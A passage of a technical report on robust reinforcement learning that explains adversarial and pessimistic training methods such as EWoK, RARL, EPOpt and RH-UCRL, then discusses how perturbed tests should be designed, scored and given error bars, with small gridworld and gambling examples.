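The matching threshold is 7.73, and the KL divergence from the nominal kernel is 0.019. The crash probability under the reweighted kernel is 0.053, which is above the break-even point of 0.028, so the best policy under that kernel drives slowly. The result depends heavily on the temperature. The crash probability would be 0.022 at a temperature of 80 and 0.53 at a temperature of 2.

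### Resampling next states

The theorem needs the nominal probabilities, but EWoK makes do with samples. At each training step:

1. The agent takes an action in the current state.
2. The simulator draws $N$ candidate next states for that same state and action, all under the nominal dynamics.
3. The algorithm picks one candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(-v/\kappa)$, where $v$ is the learner's current estimate of the candidate's value.
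4. The episode continues from that candidate, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the policy and the value function on the resulting transitions.

Wang and colleagues use the average value of the batch as the threshold. This multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which candidate the algorithm picks. They also use one temperature $\kappa$ for all states. When the divergence from the nominal kernel is small, it is roughly the variance of the next state's value divided by $2\kappa^2$. The uncertainty set is therefore wide in states where the next state's value varies a lot and narrow elsewhere.

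The number of draws limits how closely the samples follow the worst-case kernel. With the numbers above, the average crash probability after resampling is:

| Draws $N$ | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.052 |
| Exact reweighting | 0.053 |

With $N = 1$, the algorithm has only one state to pick, so it returns the nominal model. With 10 draws, 82% of batches contain no crash, and in those the algorithm has to pick a safe state. When a batch contains one crash, the algorithm picks it with probability 0.23. Even at a temperature close to zero, the crash probability can't exceed 0.18 with 10 draws, because only 18% of batches contain a crash. The number of draws therefore also limits the adversary, especially when disasters are rare.

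Wang and colleagues used 10 or 15 draws and temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2. They found that using few draws limited the benefit, but using more didn't always increase it. With the SAC learning algorithm, the extra simulation lengthened a training run on the walker from about five hours to six.

With Gaussian noise, resampling acts much like a constant shift in the next state. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the value changes by $g$ per unit of the state, exact reweighting at temperature $\kappa$ moves the average next state by $g\sigma^2/\kappa$ towards states with lower value, without changing the spread. The cart's position had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. If the value fell by 10 per metre, a temperature of 0.1 would shift the average next position by 0.01 metres, or one standard deviation. Resampling from 15 draws can't shift the average by more than about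 1.7 standard deviations, because that is how far out the most extreme draw lies on average.

Under deterministic dynamics, all $N$ candidates are identical, so EWoK is the same as ordinary training. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a state and draw from it again, which a physical robot can't do. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing the candidates from a learned model instead.

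### Does the estimate converge?

At the start of training the value estimates are wrong, so the reweighting favours the wrong states. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated correction fixes this when every calculation is exact. They hold the policy fixed, compute its value $v_n$ under the current kernel $P_n$, use that value to reweight the nominal kernel, and repeat. The error shrinks by at least the discount factor each round:

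$$\max_s \lvert v_n(s) - v_{\text{robust}}(s) \rvert \le \gamma^n \max_s \lvert v_0(s) - v_{\text{robust}}(s) \rvert$$

Here $v_0$ is the value under the nominal kernel. Each new kernel is the worst response to the current values, so the values never rise between rounds. They can't fall below the robust value because every kernel belongs to the uncertainty set. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 22 rounds at a discount of 0.9 and 230 at 0.99. One round is enough for the policy that always drives fast. There are only two outcomes, so the KL budget determines the worst crash probability regardless of the exact values.

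In the proof, the algorithm recomputes the threshold and temperature in every round to match the radius. The theorem doesn't cover the version that Wang and colleagues ran, which has a fixed temperature, a finite number of draws, a neural network for the values and a policy that keeps changing.

### Pessimistic world models

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, avoid repeated draws by training a neural network to predict the dynamics. Their method, RMBPO, extends an existing algorithm (MBPO) in which the agent learns such a model from its experience and trains mostly on simulated steps. The model outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. RMBPO adds a second network that takes this distribution as input and returns a more pessimistic one. In effect, the second network, $g$, minimises

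$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\, D_{\text{KL}}(g \,\|\, p) + \eta\,(r + \gamma V(s')) \,\big]$$

where $p$ is the ordinary learned model and $V$ is the estimated value. The KL term keeps the two models close, and the other term lowers the return. A larger $\eta$ allows more pessimism. If $g$ could be any distribution, the exact minimiser would be $p$ multiplied by $\exp(-\eta(r + \gamma V))$ and rescaled to sum to 1. This is EWoK's reweighting with $\eta$ in the role of $1/\kappa$, except that the rewards can change too.

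The networks can only produce Gaussians, so RMBPO can shift and stretch the predicted motion but can't add a separate crash outcome. RMBPO's KL term measures distance from the learned model, so the uncertainty set has the wrong centre if that model is wrong. Like Wang and colleagues, Herremans and colleagues had to add noise to their simulator's actions to make a KL set usable.

For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the pessimistic model predicted faster torso rotation, slower rotation of the thigh and leg joints that control the robot, and slower forward movement than the ordinary model did. These changes would make the hopper harder to keep upright and would lower its reward.

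*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* uses a different construction, which works even when the next state is deterministic. It moves each observed next state to a nearby state with a lower value. The agent collects data normally and uses the moved states only to calculate its value estimates. The paper proves that this gives the same result as the robust Bellman operator for a set of transition models that limits the average cost of moving probability between states. This average cost generalises the Wasserstein distance. In the paper's experiments, the cost depends on the relative change in each coordinate's movement. For example, if an action normally moves two coordinates by 2 and 4, and the perturbed movements are 2.2 and 3.6, each has changed by 10% and the cost is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

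### Generating bad trajectories

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar weighting to whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Their method, AD-RRL, generates them with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data through many small denoising steps. A model that predicts one step at a time feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors build up. Generating the whole trajectory at once reduces this buildup.

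AD-RRL aims to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $f$ of trajectories. CVaR is also the lowest average return that an adversary can reach by reweighting trajectories without making any trajectory more than $1/f$ times as likely. This limit applies to the trajectory as a whole, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few disastrous steps. In the fast and slow problem with $f = 0.1$, the worst tenth of fast drives are those that crash within about the first five steps, and their average return is 2.68, while slow driving still returns 8.0.

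Training alternates between the real environment and a diffusion model. The agent collects trajectories under the unperturbed physics, and the algorithm uses them to train the diffusion model and a second network that predicts returns. The diffusion model then generates new trajectories from real starting states. At every denoising step, the algorithm shifts the states to lower the predicted return, while separate guidance keeps the actions consistent with the policy. The policy then trains on the generated trajectories.

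The fraction $f$ determines the size of the shifts. Their total KL budget is $\log(1/f)$, or 2.3 for the worst tenth, split equally across the $K$ denoising steps. Foffano and colleagues show that, with enough denoising steps, no trajectory becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely. The generated trajectories are therefore no worse on average than the true worst fraction under the model, but they may be milder. They also remain plausible under the training physics. Foffano and colleagues suggest this may be why returns fell under extreme changes in some tests.

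### Forces and altered actions

EWoK moves the noisy next state, much as a push would. An adversary can also apply forces directly in the simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue that errors in a model act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the point of contact. They therefore train a second policy, the adversary, to apply harmful forces. The experimenter chooses where these forces act: on the centre of the pendulum, on the hopper's foot, or on both feet of a two-legged walker.

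At every time step, both policies observe the state and act, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent trains for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed agent, and the two keep alternating. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise overfit to one pattern of forces. The training model is the simulator plus the current adversary. The maximum force corresponds to the radius, and when it is zero, RARL is ordinary training.

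The learned forces made physical sense. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed it in the direction of travel, so the agent had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the agent could have slowed down to steady the pole.

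*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* instead gives the adversary some control over the agent's own actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, like an occasional sudden shove. In the other, the robot always executes a blend of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

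This is more like a constant force, such as extra weight. In both versions, one number, $\alpha$, replaces an explicit uncertainty set.

The replacement version is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. It always has an optimal deterministic policy, and exact algorithms for it converge. The blended version may need a random policy. For robots, one neural network is trained as the agent and another as the adversary, which the paper describes as a heuristic without a convergence guarantee. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

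The adversary can only choose from the agent's own actions. In the fast and slow problem, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst it can do to a fast driver is replace a tenth of the steps with slow ones. Fast driving is then worth 8.43 and slow driving is still worth 8.0, so training keeps the fast policy. No action has a crash probability above 0.02, so this adversary can't reproduce the higher crash risk of an icy road.

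### Changing the physical parameters

EPOpt and M2TD3 change the physics directly. EPOpt, as Pinto and colleagues describe it, varies parameters such as friction and mass, and trains on the trajectories with the lowest returns. Its objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the sampled simulators. Training on all the trajectories would be domain randomization, while training on only a very small fraction with the lowest returns approaches the worst case.

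The invented table near the start of the report, with its three pole lengths, illustrates the difference. If EPOpt used the worst third of the lengths, it would score each policy on its single worst length and choose policy C, with 260 steps. If it used the worst two thirds, it would average each policy's two worst lengths, giving 295 steps for B, 270 for C and 125 for A. It would then choose B, as domain randomization would.

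In M2TD3, an adversary searches a range of physical parameters, set by the experimenter, for the values that give the current policy its lowest return. The policy trains on those values instead of on random draws. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) falls between random sampling and this search, since its adversary shifts a whole distribution of pole masses and lengths.

These methods keep physical parameters linked across states, so the adversary can't create the impossible combinations that rectangular sets contain. But the experimenter has to know in advance which parameters might change and have a simulator that can change them.

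### Exploring with both players

An adversary that learns from experience also has to explore, since it can't exploit a weakness it has never encountered. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) presents RH-UCRL, a method in which both the agent and the adversary explore. RH-UCRL learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions. For each prediction, the model also estimates the uncertainty due to limited data, separately from the environment's noise.

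This uncertainty gives two estimates of the return for any pair of policies. The optimistic estimate assumes that the true next state lies wherever in the model's error range is best for the agent, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst place. In each episode:

1. The agent's policy maximises its worst-case return over all adversaries, using the optimistic estimate.
2. The adversary's policy minimises the pessimistic estimate against that agent.
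3. Both policies act in the real system, and the new data reduce the model's uncertainty.

The algorithm returns the agent policy with the highest pessimistic estimate. The adversary may apply forces, alter actions or set a physical parameter such as mass. An adversary that sets a parameter ignores the state and always takes the same action.

For some standard statistical models of the dynamics, Curi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best robust policy goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the algorithm can solve the max-min problem in step 1. The bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so it guarantees little for robot tasks with hundreds of steps. For those tasks the method uses neural networks, which may not meet the assumptions.

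### What each method needs

| Method | What the adversary controls | Access needed in training | Does training vary the physical parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWoK | The choice among $N$ sampled next states | Repeated draws from one state | No |
| RMBPO | The predictions of a learned model | Ordinary interaction | No |
| Optimal transport perturbations | The next states used in value estimates | Ordinary interaction | No |
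| AD-RRL | Generated trajectories | Ordinary interaction | No |
| RARL | Forces on chosen parts of the body | A simulator that accepts outside forces | No |
| Action-robust training | Some actions, or part of every action | Control over the executed actions | No |
| EPOpt | The selection of the worst trajectories | A simulator with adjustable parameters | Yes |
| M2TD3 | Physical parameters within a range | A simulator with adjustable parameters | Yes |
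| RH-UCRL | Forces, actions or a physical parameter | A system on which the adversary can act | Only if the adversary controls a parameter |

The last column affects how to read a parameter sweep. A policy from EPOpt or M2TD3 may have been trained on the same masses that appear in the test, while an EWoK or RARL policy was not. Test parameters can also influence a method indirectly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* never varied mass during training, but it chose $\alpha$ and other settings by comparing trained hoppers across a range of masses. It then used the same settings on the other robots, so the results on those robots are a cleaner test.

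The access column matters most outside a simulator. RH-UCRL can learn on a real system, but the adversary must be able to act there. Curi and colleagues give the example of a car's brakes, where the adversary could change the road surface. RMBPO, AD-RRL and the optimal transport method run their adversaries only on the computer, so they add no deliberate disturbances during data collection.

### When adversarial training fails

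If the adversary is too strong, the agent fails whatever it does and gets little information about which actions are better. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task. The replacement version of action-robust training did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum. The paper on that method gives two possible reasons, an overly strong adversary and settings carried over from the hopper.

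Alternating training can also cycle instead of converging. Suppose an agent always picks the best of the three policies in the invented table for the current pole length, and the adversary then picks the worst length for that policy. The agent starts on the nominal pole with policy A, and the adversary picks length 2.0. The agent switches to C, so the adversary changes the length to 1.0. The agent then switches to B, and the adversary returns to 2.0. From then on the agent alternates between B and C. If training stops on B, the robust return is 150, although C would have given 260.

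Changing the adversary more slowly can help. Herremans and colleagues set the learning rate of their pessimistic model to a tenth of the ordinary model's rate, which made returns vary much less during training. For action replacement, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* proposes moving the adversary only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its best response each round. In the exact version, each round then multiplies the error by $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. At a discount of 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for a full step and 0.99 for a tenth of a step, so the smaller step makes convergence roughly ten times slower. The main experiments, which used neural networks, updated the agent ten times for every update of the adversary. Updating the adversary more often than the agent made the policies worse.

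An adversary may also settle on one weakness and stop looking for others. Curi and colleagues saw this in a simplified version of RH-UCRL, whose adversary minimised the expected return instead of the pessimistic estimate. On the inverted pendulum, where it controlled the mass, the adversary quickly chose a small mass and never changed it. The agent learned to balance only that light pendulum and performed poorly with other masses. In the full method, a mass with little data has a wide error range and therefore a low pessimistic estimate, which encourages the adversary to try it.

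An agent can score well in training despite this failure, because it meets only one adversary. In their tests with adversarial forces, Curi and colleagues therefore froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. Two methods that had learned to balance the pendulum against their own adversaries failed against the new ones.

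## How the perturbed test is designed and scored

Curi and colleagues tested each frozen policy by training a new adversary against it. More often, experimenters change physical parameters such as mass or friction and record the policy's return. The parameters they choose, the size of the changes and the way they combine the results into a score can affect which of two policies looks better.

### Choosing the perturbations

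A test can't distinguish two methods if changing the parameter hardly affects the task or makes every policy fail. The ordinary policy's curve helps show whether a perturbation has either problem.

Measurements of the real system are the best guide to how large the changes should be. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for a two-armed robot under four levels of delay between a command and its execution. The delay in logs from the real robot was 83 milliseconds, which matched the second level, so the test covered both shorter and longer delays than the real one.

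The spacing of the test values also matters. Halving a mass changes it by the same factor as doubling it, but by a larger factor than multiplying it by 1.5. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated robots, lets the friction for a two-legged runner range from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.4. About nine in ten evenly spaced values lie above the nominal one, so slippery floors have little effect on their average score.

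### Curves, grids, random draws and adversaries

The simplest design varies one parameter at a time and holds the others at their nominal values. Testing ten values for each of three parameters requires 30 test models. The curves show where a policy starts to fail, but they don't show how parameters interact. A robot might cope with a heavy torso or a slippery floor but fall when it faces both. Chen and colleagues changed physics, sensing and timing together in a hopping task and a pushing task. The two strong methods they tested lost more than half their nominal score, more than they lost under any one change alone.

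A grid tests every combination of parameter values. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 models and five give 100,000. Zouitine and colleagues vary at most three parameters.

With random draws, the number of test models doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a $0.99^{300} = 0.049$ chance of succeeding in 300 episodes, each on a newly drawn model. If a policy succeeds in all 300, the experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate under that distribution is below 1%. The test doesn't measure how bad the rare failures are, or the failure rate under a different distribution.

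An adversary searches for bad conditions instead of sampling them. The experimenter treats the frozen policy as part of the environment and trains a new agent whose reward is the negative of the policy's reward. If the adversary can only set masses and friction before the episode starts, a standard optimiser can do the search. An adversary that acts at every step needs reinforcement learning, and it can usually reduce the policy's reward further.

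For a fair comparison, every policy should face adversaries with the same powers and the same training budget. Zouitine and colleagues tested policies from RARL and from action-robust training against the adversaries they had trained with. They warn against ranking the two methods by these scores, because the RARL adversary applied forces and the action-robust adversary altered actions.

### Fixed or changing within an episode

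*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) separates variation by time scale. A parameter such as mass stays constant within one version of the environment, the starting state changes with each episode, and noise changes at every step. Chen and colleagues tested both constant and gradual changes in the strength of the hopper's motors. Strength was 80% of normal throughout the episode in one test, fell from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps in another, and cycled between 80% and 120% in a third.

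The same range of parameter values can be much harder for a policy when the value stays fixed than when it changes at every step. Suppose a changed parameter moves a robot 1 centimetre off course at each step, either left or right. If the direction stays the same for 100 steps, the robot ends up 1 metre off course. If the direction changes at random at every step, the errors mostly cancel and the typical deviation is 10 centimetres, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. However, a policy with memory can estimate a fixed value from the robot's recent motion and correct for it.

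### Inside or outside the training range

Some policies are trained on varied physics, so a test may fall within their training range. A drop in return within that range suggests that training didn't fully succeed or that no single policy suits the whole range. A test outside the range measures how well the policy extrapolates.

Chen and colleagues tested these cases separately on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. During randomized training, its link masses varied from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal values, and the friction of its contacts varied from 0.2 to 1.1. Six test conditions were inside the training ranges, 18 were on the boundary, and five were outside, with changes such as 1.5 times the normal mass or a friction of 0.1. Two more conditions used normal physics.

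A test model can also be rare in training even when its parameters are all within the training ranges. If training draws three parameters independently and uniformly, only one episode in 1,000, on average, has all three in the top tenth of their ranges.

### Four scores

Let $J_0$ be a policy's return on the nominal model and $J_1, \dots, J_m$ its returns on $m$ test models. The common scores are:

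- the mean return, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i J_i$
- the minimum return, $\min_i J_i$
- the percentage fall on a test model, $100\,(J_0 - J_i)/J_0$
- the success rate, which is the share of episodes that meet a stated goal, such as staying upright to the end

The mean weights every test model equally, while the minimum depends on only one, so the two can rank methods differently. On the two-legged runner, Zouitine and colleagues found that RARL had a higher minimum than ordinary training with a standard algorithm, TD3 (−212 versus −546), but a lower mean (207 versus 2,351). In *Robust-Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) mention CVaR as another option. Applied to test models, CVaR averages the scores on a chosen fraction of the worst ones, so it lies between the minimum and the mean.

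The percentage fall can be misleading, as these invented returns show:

| Policy | Nominal mass | Mass +50% | Mass +100% | Mean | Minimum | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 733 | 500 | 50% |
| Y | 400 | 380 | 360 | 380 | 360 | 10% |

Policy Y has the smaller drop in return, but its return is lower on every model. Its drop is smaller because its return was lower to begin with. A robot that lies on the floor and earns the same small reward under any physics would have a drop of zero.

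The percentage also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding 1 to the reward at each step raises every return by 1,000 and doesn't change which policy is better. But policy X's returns of 1,000 and 500 become 2,000 and 1,500, so its largest fall changes from 50% to 25%. If the nominal return is negative, the formula gives the fall the wrong sign. Plotting the returns themselves, including the nominal one, avoids these problems.

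### When a new mass changes the reward

Some reward functions depend on mass directly, so the reward can change even when the motion doesn't. Suppose the reward is the speed of the robot's centre of mass. An 8-kilogram torso moves at 1 metre per second while a 2-kilogram leg swings forward at 2 metres per second. The centre of mass moves at

$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 2 \times 2}{8 + 2} = 1.2 \text{ metres per second}$$

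If the leg's mass doubles and both parts move as before, this speed rises to 1.33 metres per second. The reward rises by 11% at that moment, although the robot isn't running any better. Penalties on contact forces instead lower the reward when mass increases. A robot standing still presses on the floor with its full weight, so doubling its mass doubles the force and quadruples a penalty on the squared force.

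Two policies tested on the same model still face the same reward function, so their returns there can be compared fairly. The problem arises when a score compares returns from different models, as a percentage fall or a minimum does. A success criterion that doesn't depend on mass, such as opening a drawer by more than 30 centimetres, means the same thing on every model.

Success rates don't measure how well or how safely the robot did the task. In Chen and colleagues' drawer task, domain randomization matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that trains under a safety limit. But 84% of SPiDR's episodes kept the penalty for pushing joints to their limits within the allowed amount, while none of domain randomization's did. Estimating a success rate precisely also takes many episodes. If the true rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 episodes has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

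### Bias in the measured minimum

Suppose a policy has a true return of exactly 1,000 on each of 1,000 test models. Individual episodes vary with a standard deviation of 200, and the experimenter runs five per model. Each measured mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{5}} = 89.4$$

If the measured means follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard errors below the true value. The expected minimum is therefore $1{,}000 - 3.24 \times 89.4 \approx 710$. The policy appears to lose 29% of its return in the worst case, although no perturbation affects it.

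More test models make the bias larger, and more episodes per model make it smaller:

| Episodes per model | 10 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 862 | 776 | 710 |
| 20 | 931 | 888 | 855 |
| 100 | 969 | 950 | 935 |

CVaR has the same bias to a lesser degree. With five episodes on each of 1,000 models, the average of the lowest tenth would be about 843.

The bias can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a second policy has a true return of 900 on every model and an episode standard deviation of 100. Its measured minimum would be about 755, higher than the first policy's 710, even though its true return is lower on every model.

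Training several policies and averaging their minimum returns doesn't correct the bias, because each minimum is too low by the same amount on average. Averaging the policies' returns on each model before taking the minimum reduces the noise, but it gives the worst case of their average return, which hides some failures if different policies fail on different models.

The remedy is to use two batches of episodes:

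1. Run the policy on every test model and find the one with the lowest mean.
2. Discard those returns and run new episodes on that model alone.
3. Report the mean of the new episodes.

In the example, the new mean would be 1,000 on average. The first batch must still be large enough to find a bad model. If one of the 1,000 models had a true return of 900, five episodes per model would identify it only about 2% of the time, and 100 episodes about 95% of the time.

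### Why a grid gives only an upper bound

Even with no sampling noise, the lowest return on a grid inside the uncertainty set is only an upper bound on the robust return. The worst case may lie between grid points, as it did for policy C in the pole-length example, and adding points can lower the grid's minimum but never raise it. If the return always falls as each parameter moves in one known direction, the worst case is at a corner of the range, and a grid that includes the corners will find it. But the return could dip at an intermediate mass, for example if a leg swings in step with the robot's stride only at that mass. The lowest return found by an adversary's search is also only an upper bound, because a stronger search might find a lower one.

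A single noisy minimum isn't a reliable upper or lower bound on the robust return, because noise tends to lower it and gaps in the grid raise it. The two-batch method gives an upper bound, with a small margin for sampling error. If the second batch has 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 200, the standard error of its mean is 20. The robust return is below that batch's mean plus 33 with about 95% confidence, though it could be much lower.

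### What each method knew before the test

Zouitine and colleagues distinguish between methods that sample only from the nominal model and methods that can sample from the whole uncertainty set. They expect the first group to do worse because it cannot learn from transitions it never samples.

A training method has an advantage if it varies the same parameters as the test, even over different ranges. Chen and colleagues used domain randomization to train policies for three walking and hopping robots, varying gravity, body dimensions and motor strength within 10% of their normal values. They trained the ordinary policies without this variation. Their main test changed the same three quantities by up to 40%.

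Gu and colleagues distinguish "in-training" tests, where disturbances are present in both training and testing, from "post-training" tests, where they appear only in testing. A good in-training result shows that an algorithm can learn despite disturbances, but not that the policy generalises to new ones.

### Tuning on the test models

Every robust method has a setting that controls how pessimistic it is, such as the radius of a KL set or the share of actions given to an adversary. If the experimenter tries several values and keeps the one that scores best on the test models, the reported score is too high. Suppose ten settings all have a true score of 800, and each measured score has a standard error of 30. The highest measured score will average about 846. An ordinary policy with the same true score but no such setting is tested only once, so its measured score averages 800.

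More episodes would remove this advantage, but tuning also fits the radius to the perturbations in the test. Someone deploying the policy wouldn't know the size of those perturbations in advance. Choosing the training checkpoint that tested best causes the same problem.

Tuning on the unperturbed model favours settings with little pessimism, so it isn't a good alternative. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing algorithms by training return led to the wrong choice when the aim was generalisation. The usual solution in machine learning is a separate validation set. Here, an experimenter could choose the radius using changed masses, fix it, and report results on changed friction. The experimenter should try the same number of settings for the ordinary policy, such as different learning rates.

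### Equal training budgets

A robust method may also score higher because it trained for longer. Training can be matched by environment steps, simulator calls or hours of computing, and these measures can conflict. Chen and colleagues gave most methods based on SAC one million steps and most methods based on PPO two million, yet on a simulated walker the PPO run took 0.8 hours and the SAC run 1.6. Two adversarial methods based on PPO had about five million steps, following the settings in their original publication, so part of any gain over ordinary PPO could come from the extra training.

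The number of training steps can also differ widely from the number of simulator calls. EWoK with 15 draws needs 15 million simulated transitions for one million training steps. Also training the ordinary policy on 15 million transitions would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of training.

### Training runs and error bars

Extra test episodes can't make up for too few training runs, because policies differ from run to run. Suppose the true returns of policies from different runs have a standard deviation of 150, and episodes of one policy have a standard deviation of 200. With $n$ runs and $k$ episodes per run, the standard error of the overall mean is

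$$\sqrt{\frac{150^2}{n} + \frac{200^2}{nk}}$$

Ten runs with five episodes each give a standard error of 55. Five runs with 100 episodes each give 68, despite having ten times as many episodes in total. Treating those 500 episodes as independent would give 11, which is far too small.

Zouitine and colleagues report means and standard deviations over ten runs, scaled so that the mean worst-case score is 0 for ordinary training and 1 for M2TD3. For a humanoid learning to stand up, the standard deviations were 2.27 and 3.32, so the gap of 1 has a standard error of about 1.3 and could easily be due to chance. For a four-legged robot, they were 0.34 and 0.27, so the standard error is about 0.14 and the difference is clear.

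One failed run can greatly lower a mean. Take eight runs with returns of 100, 820, 850, 880, 900, 910, 930 and 950. Their mean is 793, which is lower than seven of the eight. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, which gives 885. It describes a typical run better, but it hides that one run in eight failed, which matters to someone who can train only once. Experimenters should not apply the interquartile mean across test models, because it would remove the worst quarter of them from a test of robustness.

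A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might change with a different set of training runs. The experimenter samples eight runs at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and computes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The experimenter must sample whole runs, since episodes from one policy share its strengths and weaknesses. In the example, about a third of the samples leave out the failed run, because $(7/8)^8 = 0.34$, while others include it two or more times, so the interval for the mean is wide. With only a few runs, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. They also don't correct the bias in a minimum, so the experimenter should first apply the two-batch method to each run and then resample the corrected values.

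## Experiments in small discrete environments

In a problem with at most a few hundred states, a computer can find the best robust policy exactly. Experimenters can then measure a learning algorithm's error by comparing the policy it learns from samples with the exact one. If the exact robust policy does badly in a perturbed test, the problem lies in the robust objective or the uncertainty set, and more samples won't help.

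The gambling game of Panaganti and Kalathil is small enough to analyse by hand. A gambler bets on coin flips until she has $100 or nothing, and in training the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Suppose she starts with $50 and doesn't discount. If she always bets $1, she reaches $100 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{50}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of heads. If she stakes everything on one flip, she wins with probability $p$.

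| Heads probability | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets $1 each time | over 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | under 0.001 |
| Bets everything | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A gambler who makes small bets is almost certain to win with the training coin but almost certain to lose with a coin that wins with probability 0.4. If the uncertainty set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the robust choice is to stake everything, which lowers the chance of winning with the training coin by 0.40.

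In Panaganti and Kalathil's simulations, the non-robust policy's success rate also fell drastically as the heads probability dropped below 0.6, and the exact robust policy did consistently better. They learned robust policies from 100, 500 and 3,000 samples per state-action pair, and with enough samples, the learned policy closely followed the exact one.

### Walking beside a cliff

In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a grid to a goal on the far side of a cliff. The reward is -1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and -10 for a fall, which sends the agent back to the start. Wang and colleagues used this game to check whether EWoK, their method of resampling next states to favour bad ones, learns the right policy. Moves in the standard game always succeed, so the researchers added noise. The agent moved as intended with probability 0.9, backwards with probability 0.02, and to each side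 with probability 0.04.

Their KL set had a radius of 0.4, which lets the probability of slipping over rise from 0.04 to 0.31 for an agent walking along the edge. The chance of taking ten such steps without a fall drops from 0.66 to 0.03. The exact optimal policy therefore walks right beside the cliff under the nominal kernel but keeps away from it under the worst kernel.

EWoK learned from the nominal kernel alone, over 20,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues plotted its policy beside the exact robust one, and the two closely resembled each other. The match is a little surprising because the experiment used only five draws per step. A batch of five contains a slip over the edge with probability $1 - 0.96^5 = 0.18$, so the agent can't have trained on a slip probability above 0.18, well short of 0.31. The same actions are probably best over a wide range of slip probabilities, so the match is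 weak evidence that EWoK estimated the worst kernel accurately.

Wang and colleagues also approximated the benchmark's worst case by giving the outcome nearest the cliff as much probability as the uncertainty set allowed for each state and action. This may not be the true worst case far from the cliff, where a push away from the goal might be worse. They didn't run the Cliff Walking policies under other slip probabilities, so the experiment tests learning rather than generalisation.

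### Slipping on a frozen lake

Panaganti and Kalathil ran perturbed tests on a game called FrozenLake. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal without falling through thin ice. In the standard game, it moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. They raised this probability to 0.4 for the training model and lowered it to 0.2 for the test models. In the tests, they also sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. They ran 1,000 games per setting and recorded the share of wins.

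The robust policies consistently won more often than the non-robust one, and those learned from enough samples again closely followed the exact robust policy. The table gives the probability of moving in each direction, assuming that slips to either side are equally likely. The last column is the total variation distance from the training model.

| Model | Intended | Each side | Backwards | Distance |
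|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, 10% random actions | 0.205 | 0.385 | 0.025 | 0.195 |
| Test, 30% random actions | 0.215 | 0.355 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Test, 50% random actions | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

More random actions bring the test model slightly closer to the training model by this measure, so the horizontal axis of the sweep doesn't measure distance from it. All three test models lie well inside the total-variation set, which had a radius of 0.7. None lies inside a chi-square set of any radius, because the chi-square distance divides by the training probability of moving backwards, which is zero. The chi-square policy's success is therefore evidence that it generalises beyond its guarantee.

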